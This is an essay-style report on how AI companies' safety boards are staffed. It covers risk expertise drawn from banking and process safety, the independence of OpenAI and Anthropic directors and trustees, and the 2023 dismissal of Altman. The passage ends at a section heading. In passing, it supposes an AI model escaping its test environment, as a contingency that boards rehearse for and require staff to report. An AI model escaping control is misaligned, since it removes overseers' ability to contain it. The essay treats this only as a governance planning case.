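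British regulators, industry associations and a trade union representative agreed on a similar standard after the Buncefield fuel depot exploded in December 2005. The standard appears in the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Principles of Process Safety Leadership* (2009). The CSB later wrote guidance for offshore oil companies, *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*, after the offshore regulator declined, saying it lacked the legal authority.

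| Origin | What the board should have | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Baker panel | An independent monitor who reports to it yearly | Recommendation to BP |
| CSB, after Texas City | An outside director with experience of refineries and process safety | Recommendation to BP |
| Process Safety Leadership Group | At least one member "fully conversant in process safety management" | Voluntary commitment |
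| CSB, for offshore companies | At least one director with relevant education, experience and training; a "champion" who raises process safety at every meeting | Voluntary guidance |
| Regulation YY | At least one risk committee member who has managed risk at large financial firms | Law |

Regulation YY defines an expert by a previous job. The British principles and the CSB's offshore guidance also describe what the expert should do for the board. Under the British principles, the expert advises the other directors on the state of process safety and on how their own decisions will affect it. The advice on decisions matters because boards often affect safety through decisions that seem to be about something else, such as a budget cut, a merger or an earlier launch date.

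In April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The five years of monitoring that the Baker panel had asked for were not yet over, but they covered only BP's American refineries, not its offshore wells. That November BP appointed a new director, Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel.

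### Evidence from banks

Banks are the easiest organisations in which to study whether risk expertise on a board improves safety, because many of them publish comparable figures. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using an index of six features of a bank's chief risk officer and the board committee that oversees risk.

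Banks with higher scores for risk controls before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk is the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Higher scores also went with lower tail risk over the whole period from 1995 to 2010. In a working paper on the 74 largest listed banking companies, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that the link between strong controls and lower risk held when they compared each bank with itself in other years, so permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks cannot explain it.

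In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, judging by both their balance sheets and their share prices. These banks showed weak signs of better performance before the crisis and performed clearly worse during it. In 2011, Minton and colleagues described an earlier version of the study, which used data on commercial banks from 2003 to 2008.

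*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015), a German study of 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009, had a similar result. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better.

These results do not clearly show that risk managers make banks safer and financial experts make them more dangerous. As Balasubramanyan and colleagues note, Ellul and Yerramilli's index counts financial expertise on the risk committee as a strength. Such expertise may be useful alongside a powerful chief risk officer, or the rest of the index may outweigh any harm it does. None of the three studies isolates the effect of having a director who has managed risk, as Regulation YY requires.

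Balasubramanyan and colleagues came closer to testing the rule itself. They followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those that Dodd–Frank forced to adopt a risk committee or a chief risk officer with those that already had one. They also compared banks just above and just below the law's size thresholds, which were then $10 billion in assets for a committee and $50 billion for an officer. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the officers reduced it. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk.

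The study offers limited evidence about expertise because its comparison around the thresholds left out the largest banks, and the researchers, unable to identify the experts, could not separate committees that had one from committees that merely met on schedule. But *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) also found that setting up a committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. *Risk governance* (Gontarek and Belghitar, 2018), however, found that banks whose boards set out how much risk they were willing to take did better on both performance and tail risk.

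### Expertise and the director's goal

One explanation for most of these findings is that people who understand risk use that understanding to pursue whatever goal they have. At a bank, the goal is usually the shareholders' return, and shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else.

Suppose a troubled bank has assets of $100 billion and owes its depositors $98 billion, so the shareholders' stake is worth $2 billion. Managers propose a trade with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $20 billion. On average, it loses $5 billion. If it succeeds, the shareholders have $12 billion. If it fails, they lose their stake but no more. The expected value of the stake therefore rises from $2 billion to $6 billion. The depositors, or the public fund that insures them, face an even chance of losing $18 billion, an expected loss of $9 billion.

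A bank close to insolvency may make a risky trade because its shareholders would keep the gains, while creditors or the public would bear most of the losses. Economists call this a gamble for resurrection. A director needs some expertise to work out the possible gains and losses. Given the same figures, a director serving the shareholders should approve the trade, and one protecting the public should refuse it. An AI company's shareholders are in a similar position because they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage a model does to other people.

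Writing about the Federal Reserve's rule, Wishnick argues that directors who have managed risk at large banks learned to do it in a culture that puts shareholder value first, and that they bring that culture to the risk committee. He read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banking organisations under the rule, and ten mentioned neither the safety and soundness of the bank nor the stability of the financial system. The banks also paid risk committee members in the same mix of cash and shares as other directors. His legal analysis is the most recent research on the rule, but he did not test whether the banks with safety in their charters took less risk.

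His main example is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 and cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16 billion. In April 2022, the bank breached an internal limit on its exposure to rising interest rates. The risk committee let staff change how they calculated the limit, which removed the breach without reducing the danger. That year, the committee also approved selling hedges against higher rates, which raised short-term earnings, and allowed the bank to transfer $294 million to its parent company to support payments to shareholders. The committee met unusually often and knew about the risk. An AI company's safety committee would face a similar temptation if a model crossed a danger threshold shortly before launch and staff proposed measuring the threshold differently.

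Wishnick describes the committee as well supplied with experts, but the careers he lists are in information technology, consulting, accounting and the US Treasury, and none is in risk management. The collapse is therefore good evidence that distinguished people in and around finance can oversee a reckless bank, but weaker evidence about people who have run a risk department.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin provide better evidence on that point. They found that banks with chief risk officers expanded their use of new and complex derivatives. In their account, the officers arrived aiming to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed a good way to do it. They also propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on the officers' aims. Pernell told the University of Toronto that once a bank had a senior risk officer, managers elsewhere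 may have felt less need to police themselves.

The link between financial expertise and risk may have other explanations. A bank that plans to trade complicated products may recruit directors who understand them, so the plan would be the cause of both their appointment and the risk. Froneberg and colleagues suggest overconfidence, especially among entrepreneurs on the supervisory boards. Their German results are hard to reconcile with the argument about goals, because members of a cooperative bank generally cannot sell their shares at a profit and so gain much less from a successful gamble than shareholders do. If financial experts increased risk even there, they may have trusted their own judgement too much.

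None of the existing studies compares similar experts on boards with different goals, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The argument about goals is still the most useful one for choosing mission guardians, because the reasoning about limited losses applies to any company whose failures hurt outsiders. It implies that a risk expert will do more good on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members are barred from considering shareholders' interests in safety decisions, than on Anthropic's board, where directors must weigh them. If overconfidence or complacency is the real cause, a board with a clear safety mandate would also need members willing to challenge the expert, and managers who remain responsible for the risks in their own departments.

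### Whether the expertise carries over to AI

Few people have managed the risk of catastrophe at an AI company, so a board that wants experience of rare disasters must look mainly to other fields. Safety specialists often assume that such experience applies across industries. The US Chemical Safety Board asked BP to include experts from aviation, space exploration, nuclear energy and the undersea navy on its refinery panel. The Department of Energy (2007) then circulated the panel's findings as lessons for its own facilities. Specialists expected these choices to be useful, but nobody measured whether they prevented accidents.

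Those who write rules for board seats have been less willing to accept experience from other industries. The Federal Reserve requires experience with financial firms, and the CSB wanted someone who knew refineries. GARP (2024), a professional association for risk managers, proposed requiring direct experience of bank risk management, with separate committee members for credit, operational, technology and market risk. The proposal would also keep former regulators, such as Bernanke, off bank boards. GARP has an obvious interest in such a rule, but there is also a sensible reason for it, since a specialist knows which warning signs have preceded past failures in that industry.

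Banks and refineries can require directors to have managed risk at large firms in their industry because thousands of people have done so. A rule requiring the same experience at large AI developers would limit the choice to people from a handful of companies, many of whom own shares in one of those companies. It would also exclude people with decades of practice at tasks that AI companies have only begun to learn.

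| Field | What should carry over | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Limits set in advance; a risk officer outside the business team; rehearsals for a crisis | Reliance on past losses; treating every danger as something with a price |
| Medicine | Trials with rules for stopping; proof of safety before sale; monitoring afterwards | An approved drug stays the same, while a developer may replace its model within months |
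| Aviation | Inquiries into near misses; systems for staff to report mistakes | Confidence based on millions of flights in similar aircraft |
| National security | Experience of opponents who adapt; planning for events that have never happened | Habits of secrecy; putting national advantage before public safety |

The procedures in the middle column do not depend on a long record of accidents. For example, Regulation YY in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a large bank to plan for a sudden shortage of cash. The bank must choose early warning indicators, specify what will trigger the plan, name the team that will carry it out and test it with simulations. An AI company could prepare in the same way for a model that escapes its test environment, even if it has no idea how likely that is. A director who had taken part in such rehearsals at a bank would know that, in the first one, two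 departments often discover that each expected the other to act.

Skill in estimating probabilities carries over much less well. A bank can estimate defaults on home loans from decades of repayments, and an airline can count engine failures. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems that escape human control. An expert used to working from long records may ask for a number, receive one based on guesswork, and trust it as much as an estimate of loan defaults. Worse, the expert may conclude that a danger with no recorded losses is small.

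Risk managers differ in how much they depend on numbers. Mikes, who has studied risk management, distinguishes departments with a culture of "quantitative enthusiasm", which concentrate on measurement, from those with one of "quantitative scepticism", which give senior managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers. The sceptics' approach suits AI better, at least until the industry has more experience to measure. Whoever appoints directors could ask candidates to describe a danger they acted on before any loss had occurred, and what doing so cost the business. A former bank risk chief who can answer well is probably a better choice than someone with a more senior title who can only describe models of past losses.

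The same test applies to people already in these seats. Nakasone comes from a field in which attackers change their methods, Narasimhan comes from one that requires proof of safety before sale, and Bernanke managed a financial crisis with little recent precedent. Their experience is relevant, but before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, none of them had had to decide whether to stop an AI model. Christiano, who has tested AI models for the US government, comes closest to having AI-specific risk expertise, though testing models is different from making a large company respect the results.

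## Independence

Knowing how to handle risk is of little use to a director who is reluctant to act on it. Someone who owns shares in the company, hopes to work there or is an old friend of the chief executive has a reason to hesitate even when the evidence is clear. Five kinds of tie can have this effect on a mission guardian:

- Money: the director owns shares, receives pay beyond a fee for the work, or runs a business that buys from the company or sells to it.
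- Management: the director works for the company, or recently did.
- The commercial board: the director of a nonprofit that oversees a company also sits on the company's own board, and so reviews decisions he or she helped to make.
- The appointer: the director owes the seat to the people he or she is supposed to check, or needs their support to keep it.
- The field: the director's friends, former colleagues and likely future employers work at the company or its rivals.

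A person who is free of one tie can still be closely bound by another. A retired judge who owns no shares may have been the chief executive's choice, and a professor who has never worked in industry may have taught half of the company's researchers.

### What a stock exchange checks

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, and Nasdaq's definition of an independent director is typical of American exchanges. The director may not be an executive or employee, and may not have a relationship that, in the opinion of the company's own board, would interfere with independent judgement. The rule also names people whom the board may not call independent, whatever its opinion. Among them is anyone who:

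- worked for the company in the past three years, or has a close relative who was an executive there in that time;
- received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, not counting board fees;
- controls or is an executive of an organisation that did too much business with the company in the current financial year or the past three. The limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.

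The limit on business dealings is looser than it sounds. If an AI developer had yearly revenue of $20 billion, a bank could pay it up to $1 billion a year, and the bank's chief executive could still pass the numerical test for independence as a director of the developer.

Under Nasdaq's rules, owning shares does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. That makes sense in an ordinary company, where a director with shares has the same interest as the owners in keeping managers honest. But a director whose mandate is safety may have to protect the public at the owners' expense, so owning shares is a reason to doubt that director's independence. The rules also do not consider friendships or who proposed the candidate. Nasdaq's tests cover only the previous three years, so they cannot detect a director's hope of a future job.

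| Tie | Nasdaq's tests | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Limits on pay and business dealings; shares allowed | No shares in Anthropic and no part of its profits | No rule in the 2025 memorandum |
| Management | No employment in the past three years | Described as independent of management | No rule in the memorandum |
| Commercial board | No test | No trustee is a director | Chair must stay off it |
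| Appointer | No test | Trustees choose their successors after consulting the company | No rule in the memorandum |
| Field | Close relatives only | No published rule | No published rule |

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic is strictest about money. Trustees may not own equity in the company, and Anthropic said when Bernanke joined that they don't share in its profits either. Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested" in its prospectus. As Anthropic describes it, the rule covers only stakes in Anthropic, so a trustee could apparently own shares in a rival or in a supplier such as Nvidia. Nasdaq's independence tests would also let the directors the trustees elect own Anthropic shares.

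The Trust is less independent in how it chooses its members. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the company's founders took part. Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees have chosen every new member since then, but Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has a say, though not a veto, in who becomes a trustee, and the trustees elect most of the board that could dismiss him.

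Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a way for peers to re-evaluate one another often. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who neglects the work, but also one whom the others find difficult. This gives trustees who want another term some reason to avoid being difficult.

### Who may sit on OpenAI's boards

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025 deals mostly with the SSC chair's tie to the commercial board. The chair must be a director of the OpenAI Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group PBC. The chair has no vote on the commercial board but may attend every meeting of that board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the board's directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety and security.

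OpenAI also promised California that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It promised Delaware that at least two directors, including the chair, would stay off the commercial board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano's appointment in September 2026 satisfied Delaware's wording about a month before the deadline. California's word "current" is less clear. It could mean anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, or someone who was already a director in 2025, who would have had to give up a commercial seat. Even Not For Private Gain, which usually criticizes OpenAI, read the promise as requiring only one more nonprofit director.

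The rule about the commercial board applies only to the SSC's chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so three of the committee's five known members also vote on the company's business.

Independence from the company's money gets much less attention. The memorandum requires a majority of the commercial board to be independent, but that board decides for itself whether a director has a relationship that could compromise his or her judgement. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors, before Christiano joined, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

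- Altman has invested in companies that are OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer through its chatbot platform, Poe.
- Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers.

Some of these ties give directors a reason to be cautious, since a bank that relies on OpenAI's models would suffer if one failed badly. But a director whose company builds products on those models also has a reason to want the next one on time, and D'Angelo has to put that reason aside whenever the SSC considers a delay. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published its conflict-of-interest policy or said which directors it regards as independent.

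Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, criticises the overlap between the boards. She told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the nonprofit better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But with so many of the Foundation's directors also on the company's board, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum addresses this worry through yearly training on directors' duties to each board. The commercial company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors when other duties come before the company's interests.

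There is a reasonable case for letting safety directors also sit on the commercial board. Directors on that board hear about a new product while it is still only a budget item, long before it reaches a safety committee, and they can respond by voting on spending or on whether to keep the chief executive. The memorandum requires them to consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, whichever board they are sitting on. Two boards with no members in common might also spend their time fighting over who is in charge.

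Kolter's observer rights weaken the argument about information, because they let a director hear what the commercial board hears without joining it. The argument about voting power is harder to answer, but overlap also weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to remove the company's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove a company director, they would need six votes, so at least four people would have to vote against a colleague from that board.

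### Paul Christiano

Christiano is a hard case for any definition of independence, because he has held posts at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in the US government.

He would easily pass Nasdaq's employment test, since he left OpenAI about five years before he joined its board. He also has no vote on the company's board. But nine of the ten directors already on the Foundation's board when it appointed him also served on the company's board, so his tie to the people who appointed him is closer than it looks. He also has ties almost everywhere in the field. When he became a trustee at Anthropic, its chief executive was a former colleague from OpenAI. METR, which is now examining OpenAI's largest training run, began as a team inside his Alignment Research Center, so he may have to judge findings from people he used to work with.

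The OpenAI Foundation announced in a footnote that, as a senior technical adviser to the government, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, whichever company made them. The broader recusal makes sense because a government tester sees confidential information about OpenAI's rivals. But both recusals limit his work for the government, not his work for OpenAI. The government can no longer use him to test models, which is the experience the Foundation praised.

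The footnote lists no SSC decisions from which Christiano will recuse himself, and it is hard to see what a useful recusal would be. His former colleagues work throughout the industry, so he would rarely vote if he stood aside whenever one of them was involved. His actions despite these ties are better evidence of his independence. For example, he published his criticism of the industry on the day he joined.

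### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Cuéllar had far fewer ties to the industry. He came to the Trust from a foreign policy institute, and as a trustee he could hold no stake in Anthropic. In August 2026 he left the Trust to become the Anthropic executive in charge of policy and government relations. Executives of AI companies usually receive shares, so the new job probably gives him a stake in the company.

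Anthropic's announcement mentions no waiting period and does not give the date when discussions about the job began. While Cuéllar was a trustee, the Trust elected Narasimhan to the board, appointed Bernanke as a trustee and left Kreps's seat on the board empty. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced any of this, but outsiders cannot check. The other trustees also now know that the company may offer one of them a senior post, and a trustee who wants one has reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it.

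The ban on equity doesn't address this, because it applies only while a trustee is in office. Christiano looks less independent than Cuéllar on paper, but Cuéllar's case reveals a larger gap in the rules.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off rule makes people wait before they move between a company and a body that oversees it. American law has such rules for comparable jobs. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. Federal officials may not take part in a matter that affects the finances of an organisation they are negotiating a job with.

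Similar rules would have treated the two men very differently.

| Rule | Christiano | Cuéllar |
|---|---|---|
| No work for the company in the three years before appointment | Passes, since he left OpenAI in 2021 | Passes |
| No job at the company for one year after leaving the seat | No effect so far | Could not start at Anthropic until August 2027 |
| No part in decisions once talks about a job begin | No effect so far | Would have stood aside during the talks |

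A longer wait before appointment would do more harm than good in AI. A ten-year rule would exclude Christiano and nearly everyone else who has trained a large model, since the companies that train such models have existed for little more than a decade.

A waiting period after a trustee leaves has much smaller drawbacks. It does not shrink the pool of people who know the subject. It would put off candidates who want to keep their options open, but they may be the ones a safety mandate can most easily do without. One year might not be enough, because a trustee could still expect a valuable job afterward, and a company could agree to the job privately and announce it later. If Anthropic promised not to hire any trustee for two or three years after they left, outsiders could easily check whether it kept the promise.

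The rule about job talks is the least burdensome, and it applies when the temptation is greatest. But it depends on people reporting conversations that may begin with a vague remark over lunch, so it works best with a waiting period.

### Why experts have more ties

Each independence requirement shrinks the pool of qualified directors by excluding people who have been close to the work, which is also how they keep their knowledge up to date. As an invented example, suppose 500 people in the world could design and run a test of whether an AI model deceives its developers. If 300 of them work for AI companies, 200 remain. If half of those own shares in one of the companies or depend on one for research money, 100 remain. If half of those have a close friend or recent co-author on the staff, an appointing body that requires all five kinds of independence has 50 people to choose from, some of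 whom may not want the job or be good at it.

Even Kolter, who has spent his career in universities, has some history with OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter knew the founders well enough to attend the company's launch party in 2015. That wouldn't disqualify him, but it shows how small the field was when today's senior researchers entered it.

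Anthropic has mostly dealt with the conflict by choosing people from other fields. Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety is partly about this choice. The ban on equity may have contributed to the choice, since many AI researchers own shares that have risen greatly in value, though many academics own none.

Some ties create more severe conflicts than others. A researcher can sell or give away shares and leave a job, so a strict rule about current money and employment loses few candidates who really want the seat. People cannot give up friendships in the same way, and a rule against friendships would be intrusive and easy to evade, so disclosure is more realistic. If directors know that a colleague once supervised the head of the evaluation team, they can discount that colleague's praise of the team. They may also value the connection,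 because worried employees sometimes talk to a friend before a committee.

### What managers tell a strict board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira make a different argument against maximum independence in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and information from the chief executive helps it do both. An executive who describes a problem candidly gets better advice, but also gives the board what it needs to intervene.

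A simplified version of the model shows how this can backfire. Let *A* be the value of good advice to the chief executive, *L* the cost to the chief executive of being overruled, and *m* the probability that a fully informed board would overrule. A chief executive who is free to stay silent will share the information only if

*A* > *mL*, or equivalently *m* < *A*/*L*.

If the chief executive gains 2 from advice and loses 10 from being overruled, they will be candid with any board that would intervene less than 20% of the time. A fairly friendly board that would intervene 15% of the time hears about the problem and sometimes acts on it, while a strict board that would intervene 60% of the time is not told and so cannot act. Making a board stricter therefore improves oversight up to the 20% threshold, but may make it much worse beyond that.

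Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to management. They also found that this argument against independence does not apply to companies with separate boards for advice and oversight, as many in Germany have, because the chief executive can ask the advisory board for advice without alerting the other.

OpenAI's structure is close to having two boards. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the job of monitoring, so on this reasoning it can be as strict as it likes. But three of its members also sit on the commercial board, so an executive who raises a problem with that board has in effect raised it with them. This helps the SSC learn about problems if executives report them anyway, but if executives keep quiet as a result, neither board finds out. Kolter's observer rights do not solve this, because they entitle him to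 what the commercial board receives, and if management tells that board less, he receives less too.

The Trust has a broad right to request information, but Morley and colleagues note that Anthropic may refuse if the cost or effort would be clearly unreasonable and clearly outweigh the benefit. The right is also of limited use to trustees who don't know what information exists.

In the model, the board learns only what the chief executive chooses to reveal. In practice, a board can also require staff to report certain events, such as an AI model's escape from its test environment, and it can hear directly from outside evaluators, as the SSC will from Transluce. These sources let a board be much more independent and still get the information it needs. A board that relies on the chief executive alone may lose some of the benefit of its independence.

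Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when new regulation forced companies to have more independent boards, chief executives became more closely connected to their other top executives, by appointing them or through existing social ties. This did not happen where the new independent directors had social ties to the chief executive. Chief executives who cannot have allies on the board apparently find them among their managers. In companies that outsiders find hard to understand, these connections were associated with better financial performance, so shareholders did not necessarily lose. The effect is more worrying for safety, because managers who owe their careers to the chief executive are less likely to go over that person's head with a concern.

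### Studies of independent directors

Much of the evidence on independence concerns how boards treat chief executives, since pay and dismissals are easy to observe. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) found that 87% of boards at large American companies were independent in the usual sense, with no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. Only 62% were independent when social ties, such as a shared university or home region, were also counted. Boards without either kind of tie paid their chief executives significantly less, linked pay more closely to results and were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly.

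In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied directors' ties to whoever appointed them at about 1,500 listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. They called directors "co-opted" if they had joined the board after the current chief executive took office. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but about half of those were co-opted, as were 47% of all directors.

Poor shareholder returns normally make a chief executive more likely to be dismissed. This link was strong on boards with an average share of co-opted directors, meaning directors who joined after the chief executive took office. It was almost two-thirds weaker where that share was one standard deviation higher, about three more seats on a board of ten, and it nearly vanished on fully co-opted boards. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay did not depend more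 on results. The formal share of independent directors explained almost none of this. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive monitored effectively, while those who had joined afterwards behaved much as if they were not independent.

Directors may differ in other ways that the data do not capture, so Coles and colleagues also used a change in the stock exchanges' rules. From 2002 the exchanges required a majority of independent directors, and companies without one had to recruit new directors. These recruits counted as independent under the exchanges' definition but as co-opted under the researchers' definition, and the earlier results mostly held. A reform meant to strengthen boards may therefore have weakened some of them. The study's measure of dismissal is rough, because it counts every chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out.

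By this measure, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are co-opted, because they joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. Every outside director at Anthropic is also co-opted, because Dario Amodei has run the company from the start. The measure is too crude for companies still led by a founder, where nearly everyone arrives later. Taylor joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and Christiano filled a seat that OpenAI had promised to two attorneys general. A more useful measure is how much influence the chief executive had over each choice. By that measure, Anthropic's duty to consult looks like a weakness in an otherwise careful design. An appointing body could fix it by consulting the company only after choosing a candidate.

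The best-known evidence against independent boards is *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012), which studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. The paper attributes the losses largely to share sales rather than to outsiders' poor understanding of the business. Firms with more independent boards raised more new capital by selling shares, which moved wealth from existing shareholders to creditors.

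A troubled bank whose assets exceed its deposits by $2 billion can lose only that much before its depositors are in danger. If it sells $5 billion of new shares at a depressed price, it can lose $7 billion. The depositors are then far safer, but the old shareholders own a much smaller part of the bank and have good reason to complain. The independent directors in the study worked for shareholders and served them badly. Directors with a safety mandate who made the same choice would have been doing their job, but they would have looked like failures in a study that measured performance by share price.

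## Business and boardroom experience

A director who is free to say no also has to make the refusal last. Business experience is supposed to help with this, but the term covers four things that people can have separately:

- People who have run a large organisation know how an order from the top reaches thousands of staff, and how it gets lost on the way.
- People who know board procedure can call a meeting correctly, gather evidence, hear the person under criticism and record the reasons for a decision.
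- People who have handled a crisis have made decisions within hours, on poor information, while staff, reporters and lawyers demanded answers.
- People with standing have the trust of investors and staff, who will give them the benefit of the doubt for a while.

A corporate lawyer may know procedure thoroughly without having managed a large department, while the founder of a successful company may be highly respected by investors but have little patience for procedure.

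The argument for requiring this experience is that safety directors must follow proper procedure when they decide to stop something, and then explain the decision and hold to it. For example, a committee might halt a model the day before its launch, after sales staff have promised it to customers. Engineers will want to know what would satisfy the committee, and opponents will look for a missed step, such as failing to show a member the evidence. Without good answers for all of them, the committee may back down within a week even if it is right about the model.

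A board that lacks legal or crisis communications expertise can hire lawyers to advise on procedure and communications advisers to help in a crisis. Credibility with investors and staff is harder to hire, because they trust particular people. OpenAI's board had advisers when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and it still reversed the decision within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

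At the start of 2023 the nonprofit's board had nine members, and three left during the year. One was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who was also a director of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The others were Shivon Zilis of Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Altman remained, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board.

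The other four directors dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2023), Ilya Sutskever was then OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who also worked at RAND, and Helen Toner directed strategy at a Georgetown University centre for security and emerging technology. So at least two of the four had first-hand business experience. But when Hoffman left, the board lost the member with the closest connection to Microsoft, a connection that was both a conflict of interest and a source of standing.

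Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. In 2023 he took his concerns to Toner. She gave video testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she called her conversation with Sutskever a starting point for the dismissal and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

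The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Much of it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not check her accounts with the colleagues they concerned, and later testified that it had not occurred to him to do so.

Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reconstructs much of what followed from testimony and trial exhibits:

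- On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.
- On Friday they told Altman and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid", with no examples. Altman testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute it", as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company.
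- Over the weekend, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Toner replied that even its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A company lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once, Fortune (2023) reported. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks were very brief.
- On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision. That night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.
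- By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. In a letter that more than 750 employees eventually signed, staff threatened to accept. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too.
- On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed.

Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The directors could legally have refused to back down. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote them out, and the lawyer's warning to Toner was contestable, since her duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival. But Microsoft's offer made her position harder to defend. If the staff had left, they would have gone on building the same kind of models at a corporation with no safety mandate. A director who cared only about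 safety could reasonably have decided that it was better to keep OpenAI, even damaged, than to lose it.

### What the outside review concluded

The new board formed a special committee of two incoming directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a short summary the following March but not the full report.

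WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust in Altman. It did not find that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances caused the dismissal. It found that the old board had described its reasons accurately in its public statement and had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

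Toner and McCauley describe the loss of trust as a safety problem in itself. In a 2024 Economist article quoted by The Decoder, they argued that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

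Their account is compatible with the review's conclusion. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes what the executive says about danger, even if it doesn't think any particular product is dangerous. For a board with a safety mandate, that is arguably reason enough. Taylor and Summers rejected the two women's account and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

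Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The outcome does not settle the dispute over Altman's firing, because the case was about what OpenAI owed Musk as a donor.

### Inexperience or incentives

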